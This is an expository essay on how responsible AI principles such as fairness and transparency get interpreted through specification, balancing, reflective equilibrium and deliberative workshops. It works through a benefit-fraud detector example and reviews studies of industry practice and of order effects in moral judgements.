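# Deliberative and participatory methods for eliciting ethical judgements about AI systems

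## Why responsible AI principles need interpretation

Deliberative and participatory methods ask people, in a structured way, what an AI system ought to do, and record their answers so that someone can act on them. Some take an afternoon and involve a single engineering team. Others bring together citizens chosen by lottery, or collect the views of thousands of people with the help of a language model. These methods exist because the ethical guidance that organisations publish for AI is mostly very general, and someone has to work out what it requires of a particular product.

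That guidance usually takes the form of responsible AI principles, which are general ethical commitments, such as fairness, transparency or human oversight, that companies, governments and international bodies publish. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) summarises the Australian government's eight principles. Under the fairness principle, AI systems should be inclusive and accessible and should not result in unfair discrimination. *The Narrowing of Values* (Moats) lists seven principles in the European Union's AI Act, including transparency, accountability and "human agency and oversight".

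In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) reported that at least 84 initiatives had published statements of AI ethics principles, and that many had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for people's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. He argued that they converged because very different parties can find values they all share only by stating them so abstractly that there is little left to disagree about.

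### What agreement leaves open

Responsible AI principles need interpretation partly because they use words such as fairness and dignity, which philosophers describe as essentially contested concepts, meaning that people can sincerely and rationally hold conflicting interpretations of them. Mittelstadt argues that the conflict stays hidden until someone tries to build something. Transparency is one example. Moats and Sonja Trifuljesko did long fieldwork at a Finnish AI ethics start-up that wanted to put transparency into practice. The start-up settled on a public register of the AI systems that the cities of Helsinki and Amsterdam use, and it consulted developers, city governments and members of the public about what the register should disclose. By the end, transparency had come to mean that developers report information about their own systems. This requires much less of a company than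 an older sense of the word, in which it opens its records to outside watchdogs. The change may have been unintentional, and Moats attributes it partly to limits on what anyone could force companies to do and partly to the parties whose support the register needed.

Principles also conflict. Sanderson and colleagues describe a bank that wants software to recognise its customers. Using images of faces as well as recordings of speech raises accuracy by 10%, but requires the bank to hold more personal data. Choosing a deep neural network over an older statistical model raises accuracy by 5%, but makes the system harder to explain. A bank that has committed to reliability, privacy and explainability must decide which to prioritise, because its list of principles doesn't rank them.

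A principle can also mean different things in different cases. Fairness in a hospital may concern which patients a system moves up the queue. In lending, fairness work has to account for legal definitions of discrimination and limits on collecting demographic data. For systems that generate text, practitioners struggle even to define a fair output, because the range of possible outputs is enormous and it is often unclear which groups they affect. These examples come from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who build AI commercially.

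Mittelstadt points out that nobody can deduce a design requirement from a principle alone. Doing so also requires facts about the technology, the setting and local norms, and someone makes a further ethical choice at each step. Agreement on the principle does not extend to those choices, so each needs its own justification.

### Specification and balancing

Medical ethicists have faced the problem of interpreting principles for longer. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out their four principles in the 1970s, and from the start they had to explain how a doctor or hospital committee gets from "do good" to a decision. Their answer combines specification and balancing.

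Specification means making a general principle precise enough to settle what it requires in a particular kind of case. The philosopher Henry Richardson, who developed the idea, described it as adding clauses to a norm to spell out "what, where, when, why, by what means, by whom, or to whom". Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, gives the example of a physician who also does research. As a clinician, she must act in the best interests of her present patients, but as a scientist she must produce knowledge that will help future ones. One specification would forbid physicians to use their own patients as research subjects. Another would allow it if the physician tells the patients about her dual role and any conflict of interest. Both rules are recognisable readings of the duty to patients, and Beauchamp acknowledges that specifying a principle involves some invention.

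van der Wilt, Grutters and colleagues (2018), in *Combining value of information analysis and ethical argumentation in decisions on participation*, work through a harder case. Makers of new blood-thinning drugs had tested them mainly on patients around 70, so nobody knew how safe they were for premenopausal women with an irregular heartbeat, who seemed more likely to bleed. Should the trials have included these women? The inquiry begins by naming the commitments that pull apart. Doctors should not offer treatments without good evidence, which favours inclusion. But the benefits of joining a trial should outweigh the harms for the person who joins, which counts against it. The next step is to ask whether either norm, as worded, is quite what one believes. Perhaps some women would accept the risk in order to help future patients, and it would be paternalistic to stop them. So the norm on benefit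 and harm gains a clause restricting it to participants "who are not altruistically motivated", the conflict disappears, and inclusion comes out as the better option.

A sceptic will object that that clause is convenient. Richardson's method guards against this by requiring the narrower norm to keep the moral force of the general one. Beauchamp adds a test of coherence with one's other norms and judgements, an approach philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Applying either test requires judgement. Van der Wilt and colleagues suggest that the people directly involved must judge whether a new wording is acceptable, so specification depends partly on who takes part.

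Balancing is reasoning about which of two conflicting norms should prevail. It produces a verdict on the case at hand, unlike specification, which produces policies. Braus (2024), in *Compassionate Principlism*, repeats Beauchamp and Childress's example of a doctor who has promised to take her son to the library but has a patient who needs her to stay late. She considers whether the library can wait and whether a colleague could cover. If the patient is likely to die without her, the patient's need prevails.

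Beauchamp and Childress set conditions on balancing so that it does not rest entirely on instinct. Sanderson and colleagues, who apply the method to AI, summarise six. Whoever overrides a principle needs a stronger justification for the one they favour, a realistic chance of achieving their purpose, and no morally preferable alternative. They must also infringe the principle as little as possible, minimise the bad effects, and treat everyone affected impartially. These conditions give the bank with the face images useful questions to ask, but they do not guarantee an answer. One team may judge the trade-off by total benefit and another by what happens to the worst-off, and both can meet all six conditions. Critics of the four principles have long objected that no underlying theory connects them, so people who use them must import values from elsewhere to reach a decision.

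Medicine relies partly on institutions to interpret its principles. Over decades, ethics committees, licensing boards and professional codes have specified what those principles require, so doctors rarely have to work from the principles alone. Mittelstadt saw nothing comparable in AI development in 2019. The field also lacked a shared aim like the patient's health, and developers had no legal duty to put users' interests first.

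### A worked example: the fraud detector

Suppose a public agency uses software to flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent. The software checks 1,000 people in each of two groups. In group A, 10% commit fraud, and in group B, 20% do. In both groups, the software catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 10% of the honest people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who commit fraud | 100 | 200 |
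| Honest people | 900 | 800 |
| Correct flags (80% of fraud) | 80 | 160 |
| Wrong flags (10% of honest people) | 90 | 80 |
| All flags | 170 | 240 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 67% |

The agency can defend its detector as fair because an honest person has the same 10% risk of being wrongly flagged in either group, and a fraudster has the same 20% chance of escaping. But flags are less reliable in group A, where more than half are wrong. Investigators who treat all flags alike will be acting on weaker evidence against people in group A.

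This is not a bug that better engineers would have avoided. Write *p* for the share of a group that commits fraud, *t* for the share of fraud the detector catches and *f* for the share of honest people it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is then

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a detector flags 80% of fraudsters (*t* = 0.8) and 10% of honest people (*f* = 0.1). In a group where 10% of people are fraudsters (*p* = 0.1), the share of flagged people who are fraudsters is 0.08/0.17, or about 47%. In a group where 20% are fraudsters (*p* = 0.2), it is 0.16/0.24, or about 67%. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups and *p* differs, this share must differ too, unless the detector never flags an honest person or never catches a fraudster.

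If the agency instead wanted flags to be equally reliable in both groups, it would have to raise the share of correct flags in group A to 67%. To do that while still catching 80 fraudsters, it would have to cut the wrong flags there from 90 to 40. Honest people in group A would then face a 4.4% risk of being wrongly flagged, and honest people in group B could fairly complain that their 10% risk was more than twice as high. Using a stricter threshold for group A would probably miss more fraud there. It would also mean using group membership to decide whom to flag. If the groups were ethnic, that would be hard to reconcile with another specification of justice, a rule mentioned by Sanderson and colleagues against distributing access to resources by ethnicity or gender. Someone else might care about how many people are investigated overall, which is 17% of group A and 24% of group B.

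"Be fair" is compatible with every one of these positions. Knowing more about the case might help to choose between them. If a flag stops a family's payments until they prove their innocence, its reliability matters a great deal. If it leads to a routine letter, it may seem enough that honest people in both groups run the same risk of being flagged. The source of the 10% and 20% figures also matters, since an agency that has investigated group B more closely in the past will have found more fraud there. Reasonable people could still disagree after weighing all this.

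### The gap between principle and practice

At present, developers make most of these choices. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 papers on how they manage and found improvement. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work. In later studies most had, and companies had created specialist roles, internal policies and routine fairness tests. Yet more than 100 of the papers described guidance or tools as too abstract to apply, including papers from 2024 and 2025.

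Fairness measures cause particular difficulty. Several interview studies in the review found practitioners who did not understand the difference between disparate impact, which compares how often each group receives a given outcome, and equal opportunity, which compares how often the system correctly identifies the true cases in each group. In one study, many practitioners ran every measure in a software toolkit, then used the ones they had picked to argue that the model was fair. A practitioner could easily do the same with the fraud detector by citing only equal opportunity, because it catches 80% of fraud cases in both groups but flags the groups at different rates.

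Lack of understanding is only one barrier to applying the principles. More than 120 papers described responsible AI work as short of staff and time, and a lower priority than product development. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster (2025) sees a mismatch between these systemic barriers and the mostly technical remedies. The evidence is biased, since 106 of the papers in the review relied on interviews, only two ran controlled experiments, and just nine included participants from Asia. It reflects what practitioners, chiefly in Western companies, report about themselves.

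Researchers commonly describe this as a gap between principles and practice that toolkits and guidelines are supposed to bridge. Some now think this description is wrong, including Ruster and Davis (2025), who argue in *The Gaps that Never Were* that the metaphor implies two separate, fixed things with a one-way path from one to the other. In the three start-ups where they did fieldwork, staff revised principles and practices together, and their values shifted as they did so.

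*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) illustrates that responsible AI principles need interpretation even in a field where nearly everyone shares a moral purpose. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. One worked on a chatbot for people who might be in danger and took privacy to mean leaving no trace. The chatbot has no accounts, does not collect internet addresses and resets after two hours without activity. Another, who gathers intelligence from the dark web, took privacy to mean keeping the collected data secure, and otherwise felt free to use it "as I see fit". A third, who builds tools for police and border settings, thought it right on human rights grounds to stop short of identifying individuals, even if this somewhat hindered investigations. One interviewee had almost nothing to say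 when asked whether demographic indicators might lead to profiling by nationality or race.

The chatbot developer and the intelligence analyst had each implemented privacy, but under different specifications that they had not debated with each other, so it would be odd to call this a failure of implementation. The sample is small, and the study included no interviews with trafficking survivors or observation of people at work. Still, the finding is consistent with the fraud detector case. The older description is also partly true, because a team that knows what fairness requires but has no time to test for it does have a gap to close. Discussion can help when people interpret a principle differently or miss a harm that others would see, but it does not solve a shortage of staff.

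### Surveys, participation and deliberation

If developers should not settle these questions alone, or not without some discipline, there are several ways to bring in other people's judgements, and these are easy to confuse. Elicitation, the broadest term, covers any way of drawing out and recording people's judgements, whether by survey, interview, vote or discussion.

The best-known example in AI ethics is the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries. The visitors were self-selected, and none had to give a reason or listen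 to an objection before choosing. The results therefore record first reactions and do not show whether visitors would have stood by their choices after deliberating.

Deliberation supplies that step. In a deliberation, people exchange reasons and may change their minds before anyone records a judgement. Participation means involving people outside the body that decides, with or without deliberation. If the agency with the fraud detector sent claimants a questionnaire, they would participate without deliberating. Its engineers could also spend a day debating wrong flags among themselves, which would be deliberation without participation. The agency could combine the two by having claimants and engineers discuss the flags together. Much of the outside involvement that Deng and colleagues found in industry resembles the questionnaire. Companies ask users to test products and report faults, usually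 through intermediaries such as user researchers and late in development, after the main design choices have been made.

Who takes part is likely to matter. A survey in the same review found that a representative sample of the American public gave more weight to transparency, accountability and privacy than AI practitioners did. *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles to practice gap* describes collaborative reflection as indispensable to putting principles into practice, and recommends including people with special knowledge of the issue. This leaves open who has the relevant knowledge and whether knowledge should be the criterion for taking part.

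There are five main answers to the question of whose judgement should guide the interpretation of these principles, and how it should be reached. The first is to rely on careful reasoners, whoever they are, whose judgements have survived sustained argument. The second is to rely on the people who build the system, since they know what it can do and can change it. The third is to rely on an informed public, through a small group that resembles the population and has had time to learn. The fourth is to leave the decision to the people the system affects, since they bear the consequences of its mistakes. The newest is to consult very large numbers of people and use AI to help them find what they can agree on.

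## The view that a robust judgement is one that survives argument

The first answer is that an ethical judgement is robust when the person who holds it has faced the best available objections and counterexamples and still has good grounds for it. The number of people who share the judgement and their professions do not matter, so one careful person could reach a robust judgement even when a large majority does not. The method behind this position is reflective equilibrium, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, dominates moral and political philosophy.

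### Rawls's decision procedure

The philosopher John Rawls published an early version of this view in 1951, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. He asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between competing interests, and compared the task with the study of inductive logic. Logicians look at how careful people weigh evidence and try to state the rules behind it. Rawls proposed to do the same with moral judgements, so he had to say which judgements to study, and whose.

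Rawls wanted the judgements of what he called competent moral judges. They have at least normal intelligence, and know the ordinary facts about the world and the particular facts of the case. They look for reasons on both sides, reconsider when they hear new ones, and try to allow for their own biases. They can also imagine other people's interests with the care they would give their own. Rawls deliberately did not define competence by what the judges conclude, because if competence meant accepting certain principles, the agreement of competent judges could not count as evidence for those principles.

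Even competent judges sometimes judge badly, so Rawls used only their considered judgements, which had to meet seven conditions:

- The judge will not suffer for the verdict.
- The judge does not stand to gain from it personally.
- The case involves an actual conflict of interests, preferably of a familiar kind.
- The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
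- The judge feels certain of the verdict.
- Competent judges have given the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places.
- The judge did not reach the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle.

The last condition prevents a circle, because a principle gains no support from verdicts that people reached by applying it.

These conditions are hard to meet in AI development. Engineers who assess their own product may gain from approving it, and the people it affects have often had no chance to state their side. The third condition excludes hypothetical cases, so the millions of answers that visitors gave the Moral Machine would not count. The sixth requires judgements to be robust across judges and over time. If a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest cannot decide, none of their verdicts qualifies.

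Rawls then looked for an explication, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same verdicts as the judges, case by case. It need not describe what the judges were thinking. A principle must pass four tests. It must match the judges' verdicts, competent judges must come to accept it freely after criticising it in open discussion, and it must help them settle cases that had divided them. They must also keep the principle when it clashes with one of their judgements. For example, Rawls observed that people often blame others for character traits that they could not have changed by choice. When shown a rule against such blame, they frequently decide that the rule is right and their judgement was wrong.

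### Narrow and wide reflective equilibrium

That final test allows principles to correct judgements as well as the reverse. Rawls put this two-way correction at the centre of his method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A thinker starts from her considered judgements and looks for principles that account for them. Where the two conflict, she changes whichever seems less secure on reflection. When her judgements and principles fit together, she has reached reflective equilibrium, though a new case or argument may disturb it. Some convictions, such as the wrongness of religious intolerance, serve as provisional fixed points.

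The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a narrow and a wide version of reflective equilibrium. In narrow equilibrium, the thinker finds principles that fit the judgements she already has, with small adjustments. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the result to a grammar, which describes what a speaker can already do. Principles that accurately described a bigot's moral judgements would therefore still be bigoted. In wide equilibrium, she must also consider rival principles and the arguments for them, and her views may change greatly. Rawls endorsed the wide version but doubted that anyone could complete it, because it requires considering every plausible principle and every relevant argument.

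Norman Daniels developed the wide version of reflective equilibrium in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1979). He argued that if a moral theory consists only of judgements and principles that account for them, nobody can justify it without giving the judgements some special authority. He therefore added relevant background theories, which might concern what a person is, how institutions behave or what psychologists know about bias. *Rawlsian Reflective Equilibrium* (Cunningham, 2014) reproduces his definition, in which a person seeks coherence among considered moral judgements, moral principles and these background theories, and can start from any of them.

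Background theories are useful only if they provide a separate check on a principle. Daniels therefore required that some of their support come from something other than the judgements the principle already explains. Otherwise the thinker would count the same evidence twice.

### One cycle with the fraud detector

Suppose an auditor reviews the benefit agency's fraud detector, which wrongly flags 10% of honest people in both group A and group B. She judges that it treats the groups fairly. Asked why, she says that a detector is fair if honest people in every group run the same risk of a wrong flag. This principle explains her verdict and others she would give, such as rejecting a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of honest people in one group and 15% in the other.

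A colleague then finds a counterexample within group A. Of its 900 honest people, 100 do seasonal work and have irregular earnings. The detector wrongly flags 60 of them, but only 30 of the other 800. The total is still 90 out of 900, or 10%, so the detector satisfies the auditor's principle. Yet an honest seasonal worker has a 60% risk of being wrongly flagged, 16 times the 3.75% risk for the group's other honest people. The auditor now thinks the agency is treating seasonal workers unfairly.

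She cannot keep both this judgement and her principle as it stands. She could revise the principle to say that no honest person should face a much higher risk of a wrong flag because of a circumstance she cannot easily change. Equal averages would then no longer show that the detector is fair, so her original verdict would be in doubt too. Or she could keep the principle and give up the new judgement. She might say that the software is bad at reading irregular earnings and the agency should fix it, but that this is a problem of accuracy, not fairness.

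Background theories can help her choose. She may hold that a public body must be able to justify a burden to each person who bears it, which favours revising the principle. This view gives her no further reason to revise the principle if she holds it only because of the seasonal workers, but it has some independent support if it also explains why courts hear appeals one at a time, whatever their average error rate. Facts also matter, including whether past investigators concentrated on seasonal workers.

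The auditor then has to look for counterexamples to the revised principle. An old conviction for benefit fraud is also a circumstance that nobody can easily change, but many people would accept that the agency should check claimants with such a conviction more often. The auditor must add a clause to the principle, explain why convictions differ, or decide that these extra checks are unfair as well.

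### From one thinker to many

So far the auditor has justified the principle only to herself. A claimant who starts from different judgements may find it unconvincing. Cunningham argues that Rawls meant the method to be social from the start, because Rawls described justification as "argument addressed to those who disagree with us". Most readers, including Daniels, have treated the method as something one person does.

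Philosophers have suggested several ways to extend reflective equilibrium. Rawls later hoped that people with different religions and philosophies would reach the same political principles by their own routes. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory of disadvantage in response. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baderin's *Reflective equilibrium* (2017) favours taking only judgements about particular cases from the public. Many people have no worked-out moral theory, so their judgements provide a more independent test of principles than those of philosophers.

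The most detailed proposal for new technology comes from Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. They apply it to the Moral Machine's results on driverless cars. They argue against programming cars to follow the majority, because this could build prejudice into the software. They also argue against ignoring the public, because this would leave the matter to moral philosophers, who disagree among themselves and may have unusual intuitions.

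The procedure begins by screening public attitudes. Researchers check that answers do not depend on the order or wording of the questions, that respondents understood the issue and had time to reflect, and that the sample represents the population. They also compare what people say with what they do. Some virtual reality studies, for instance, suggest that people are more willing to sacrifice a few to save many than their answers to hypothetical dilemmas indicate.

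A group that may include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public then tests the remaining attitudes against several ethical theories. The more theories an attitude fits, the stronger the case for letting it shape policy. The group dismisses an attitude that conflicts with most reasonable theories, however popular it is. Savulescu and colleagues use three theories. Kantian ethics, as they present it, rules out sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. Under utilitarianism, the right choice is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing. Under contractualism, it is the one people would make if they did not know which person in the crash they would be. The table shows how well four preferences fit these theories; the preference about disability comes from separate research.

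| Public preference | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more lives | Against, on a strict reading | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | Against | For | For, at least when the age gap is large | More deliberation; perhaps only large gaps should count |
| Save women over men | Against | Against | Against | Rejected |
| Save non-disabled people first | Against | Depends how far disability lowers wellbeing | Perhaps, for very severe disability | Unresolved |

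This procedure aims only to identify the policy with the broadest support from public attitudes and competing theories, whereas Rawls's method aims to find the correct general principles. The public supplies the judgements, while policymakers and experts do the final reasoning, so a survey respondent may never hear the objection that defeats her view. Savulescu and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that citizens' juries (small groups who hear witnesses and discuss the issue) deliberate first where feasible.

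Savulescu and colleagues' own example shows how easily screening can become lenient. Young men were overrepresented among the Moral Machine's self-selected visitors. Savulescu and colleagues are reassured that, among the roughly 490,000 people who gave personal details, differences in age, sex, education, income, politics and religion barely affected the results. But the visitors may still have differed from everyone else in other ways, and their answers were still first reactions rather than considered judgements. Savulescu and colleagues also favour theories that moral philosophers take seriously, which gives philosophers considerable power over the outcome. They admit that they have no formula for attitudes that some theories support and others reject, and many disputes about the fraud detector would probably involve such attitudes.

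The approach has continued to develop. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare the approach with referendums, which they say often miss the reasoning behind people's preferences. In June, Bauer (2026) circulated a job advertisement for a national research programme in Singapore that is named after collective reflective equilibrium and covers AI.

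### Discourse ethics

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that reasons make a moral norm valid, but denied that anyone can weigh them on other people's behalf. In the discourse ethics he set out in the early 1980s, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it as participants in a real discussion. They would have to accept, without coercion, the foreseeable consequences for each person's interests if everybody followed the norm. Anyone able to contribute to the discussion may take part, question any claim, introduce new claims and express their needs.

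Habermas insisted on real discussion because even a sympathetic person thinking alone imagines other people's interests from her own point of view and may not notice her mistakes. People may also come to see their own needs differently as they argue. The auditor might assume that claimants mainly fear being investigated. Claimants might answer that they could tolerate an investigation, but not six weeks without money while it runs. Under Rawls's conditions they could say so, but the competent judges would then decide. Habermas's standard requires a norm that the claimants themselves could accept. Collective reflective equilibrium also fails to meet this standard, because experts and officials settle the policy.

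The agency, however, cannot gather every present and future claimant and every taxpayer for a discussion free of time limits and unequal power, so any agreement it reaches is an approximation. Someone must then judge what the absent people *could* have accepted, which brings back the imaginative guesswork that Habermas wanted to avoid. His standard is more useful for criticising an actual process, because it directs attention to people whose objections nobody has heard.

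### Prejudice and rival equilibria

A long-standing objection to reflective equilibrium is that it can make a person's prejudices coherent without correcting them. The philosopher Richard Brandt pointed out that being confident in a moral belief is no evidence that the confidence is justified. Peter Singer suspects that many moral intuitions come from abandoned religious systems or from customs that helped earlier societies survive. Some of Rawls's filters could make the problem worse. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with far-right commitments feels a faint, uncertain pull towards equality, and a rule that discards hesitant judgements would remove the one that might have changed their mind.

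Defenders reply that this is mainly a problem for narrow equilibrium. In the wide version, Singer's account of where intuitions come from counts as a background theory, and a thinker who finds it convincing should revise the judgements it discredits. Singer considers this reply nearly empty because a method that can accommodate every criticism gives little guidance. T. M. Scanlon largely accepts this description but considers it a strength. The method still rules out treating any class of judgements as beyond question or excluding a class in advance.

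The reply works only if the thinker encounters the criticism. A team whose members share a prejudice may never produce the counterexample that would expose it. So although this view gives nobody's judgement extra weight because of who they are, it still implies that who takes part matters, because different people raise different objections.

Another objection is that careful people who start from different judgements may reach different equilibria. Scanlon advises tracing where the two lines of reasoning parted and asking whether either person would now revise that step. If neither would, he accepts that both views may be justified. Rawls was stricter in 1951, when he thought it unreasonable to be confident in a judgement on which competent people disagree. Scanlon's pluralism is reasonable as philosophy, but an agency can run only one version of its fraud detector, so it would need some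 further way of choosing, such as a vote.

### Order effects in philosophers' judgements

If judgements that survive argument are robust, professional philosophers' judgements should be unusually stable. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this by giving philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral dilemmas in different orders. In one dilemma, Switch, someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker into its path.

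Schwitzgebel (2015) reports that 73% of philosophers who saw Push first rated the two acts as morally equivalent, compared with 54% of those who saw Switch first. The questionnaire later asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. It was endorsed by 46% of those who saw Push first and 62% of those who saw Switch first. Philosophers seemed to be adjusting a principle to fit verdicts that partly reflected the order of the questions. This is troubling for reflective equilibrium, which recommends this kind of adjustment.

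Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) reports a larger experiment comparing 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 academics from other fields. Half the participants, chosen at random, were told to consider arguments for and against their first reaction and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Across all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch equally when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. This order effect was no smaller among philosophers, among people told to reflect, or among philosophers who said they had expertise or a stable opinion. Across both pairs of dilemmas in the study, the figures for ethics specialists were 26% and 56%, though there were only 99 of them and the difference from other philosophers was not statistically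 significant.

Wording also affected participants' choices. They chose between saving some people for certain and a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the question described the outcomes as deaths, and 32% did when it described the same outcomes as lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

However, the 2012 finding about principles did not replicate. In the later study, 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect when Switch came first and 62% when it came second. The evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts on cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it affects which principles they then accept.

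Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood argued that people may learn something from the first case that justifies a different answer to the second. They added that perception shows order effects too, and nobody concludes that we should stop trusting perception. Schwitzgebel replied that experts are unlikely to learn much from a brief encounter with such familiar cases. He accepts that what matters is how large and common the effects are, and for moral dilemmas he has found shifts of about 10 to 20 percentage points.

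Regina Rini argued that a philosopher who has taught these cases for years should remember her usual answer, so those who shifted may never have had a settled view. That would do little harm provided they did not build theories on such judgements. In the 2015 study, people who claimed a stable opinion shifted just as much, but Rini doubts that professionals will readily describe their opinions as unstable. Schwitzgebel accepts that two studies by the same pair of researchers are not decisive, and that most philosophers may be unaffected by the order of the cases.

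A follower of Rawls's 1951 procedure could dismiss these verdicts as hypothetical and unstable. But the results suggest that people are poor at telling which of their own judgements are unstable, so introspection is a weak way to screen them out. However, the experiments did not test the effect of argument. Participants in the reflection group typically spent about a minute alone with each dilemma, and nobody challenged their reasons. Experiments on group discussion give more direct evidence on whether argument helps.

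### What the view asks of a workshop

A workshop based on this view would need to record reasons as well as verdicts. Before the discussion, each participant would write down a judgement about a specific case and the reason for it. The facilitator, who runs the discussion without deciding its outcome, would ask for a principle that explains the judgement and then invite counterexamples. When a counterexample succeeds, the group would have an explicit chance to revise the principle or withdraw the judgement, and would record which it did and why. Given the order effects, it would also make sense to vary the order and wording of the cases across participants.

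Seeking reflective equilibrium is more demanding than the method in *A Rossian Method for Applying Principles in AI* (Andes, Lau and colleagues, 2024), which follows the philosopher W. D. Ross in having people balance conflicting principles by intuition. Andes and colleagues consider street lamps that could record sound and recognise faces to help solve crimes, and conclude that respect for people's choices about their own information outweighs the benefit. They turn to further argument when people's intuitions differ. A workshop seeking reflective equilibrium would look for counterexamples even when all the participants agreed, because they might all share the same mistake.

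## The case for deliberation by the people who build the system

The second answer to the question of whose judgement should guide interpretation limits participation to the engineers, designers and product managers who build the system, whereas almost anyone could take part in a workshop that looks for counterexamples. Supporters argue that builders make the choices that turn a principle into a product, so a judgement they do not share will probably never reach the product. They do not claim that builders reason better about ethics than other people. On this view, a judgement is robust if the team still acts on it once the discussion is over and a deadline is close.

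### Choices that only the team makes

Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, use the example of a robot that cares for elderly people to show who makes which ethical decisions. Society decides, through politics and law, whether robots should do this work at all. A company's management decides whether to build one and how to make money from it. A project team then decides what the robot should be able to do, such as whether it works alone or only assists a human carer. Developers are left to decide how to build each feature, which can still matter a good deal. If the robot uses video to interact with patients, for example, developers may find a way to store the recordings that protects privacy, or a design that stores nothing.

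Some decisions reach developers more or less by accident. People ask Google to remove information about them from its search results, and at least some of these requests ended with a software engineer, according to Gogoll and colleagues. The engineer flagged the request as a bug and in effect made the final decision, without a last check by the legal team. Gogoll and colleagues doubt that companies could afford to put an ethicist on every team or find enough ethicists who understand software. They would rather train developers to deliberate as part of their ordinary work.

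The case is stronger because the people who build a system can deliberate before its design is settled. *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2023) describes large technology companies as networks of fairly autonomous teams that often define a problem and design a solution before taking a recommendation to executives. A plan can go from vague to concrete within weeks. Review boards mostly see it later, when the team may already have dropped the alternatives. Ethics courses for individuals can come early enough, but an engineer who returns from one still has to win over colleagues. A team can also keep to a norm that most of its members privately reject, because each assumes that the others accept it. For these reasons, Lange and colleagues work with whole teams.

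Supporters also argue that developers often ignore rules that come from outside. One experiment tested whether the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, changes decisions. In it, 63 students and 105 professional developers responded to 11 short cases, some after reviewing the code. NC State (2018) reported no significant difference between the answers of those who had reviewed the code and those who had not. Reading a code once is a weak intervention, and a code may be useful in other ways, such as giving a worried employee something to cite.

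Fieldwork supports the same conclusion. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation whose governance staff had prepared templates, workflows and training on responsible AI. One data scientist skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template. Another team completed its templates after the work was done, solely to show clients that it had complied. In the project meetings that the governance staff attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. The study covered a single organisation, but that organisation already provided the sort of guidance that practitioners elsewhere say they lack.

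However, builders do not start deliberating about ethics just because nobody else does it for them. For *Ethics as a rare bird* (Lee, Gans and colleagues, 2019), an observer spent three months in a university engineering laboratory of about 70 people, working mainly on materials and mechanical engineering. The laboratory's members talked constantly, and a remark over coffee could draw in everyone nearby, but the observer never heard them raise an ethical issue. One group was developing a device that would exchange signals with the nervous system. They often discussed how to convince doctors of its value, but did not discuss the tests on human subjects that it would need or what patients would pay.

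Lee and colleagues then prompted 15 members of the laboratory to say who might be affected by their work. They mentioned funders, companies, consumers and future research. None of the engineers mentioned harms or rights, and only a business associate raised ethics unprompted. In an hour-long discussion, six influential members were quite willing to talk about responsibility, but argued that engineers see too little of the whole project to be responsible for its consequences, and assigned that responsibility to managers. This suggests that engineers will discuss ethics if someone creates the occasion. It also suggests that many of them lack a belief that this view depends on, that the decisions are theirs to make.

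### Moral imagination in Dewey and Werhane

The most developed attempt to give developers an occasion to deliberate is the moral imagination workshop, which a team at Google began running in 2019. Its name comes from a tradition in American philosophy. In 1922, John Dewey described moral deliberation as a "dramatic rehearsal", in which a person imagines taking each of several courses of action and responds, with feeling as well as thought, to what would probably happen. Deliberation starts when habit fails, in what Dewey called a problematic situation. Dewey's deliberator attends to the details of that situation and uses principles as guides to it, whereas a follower of Rawls would look for principles that fit a set of judgements.

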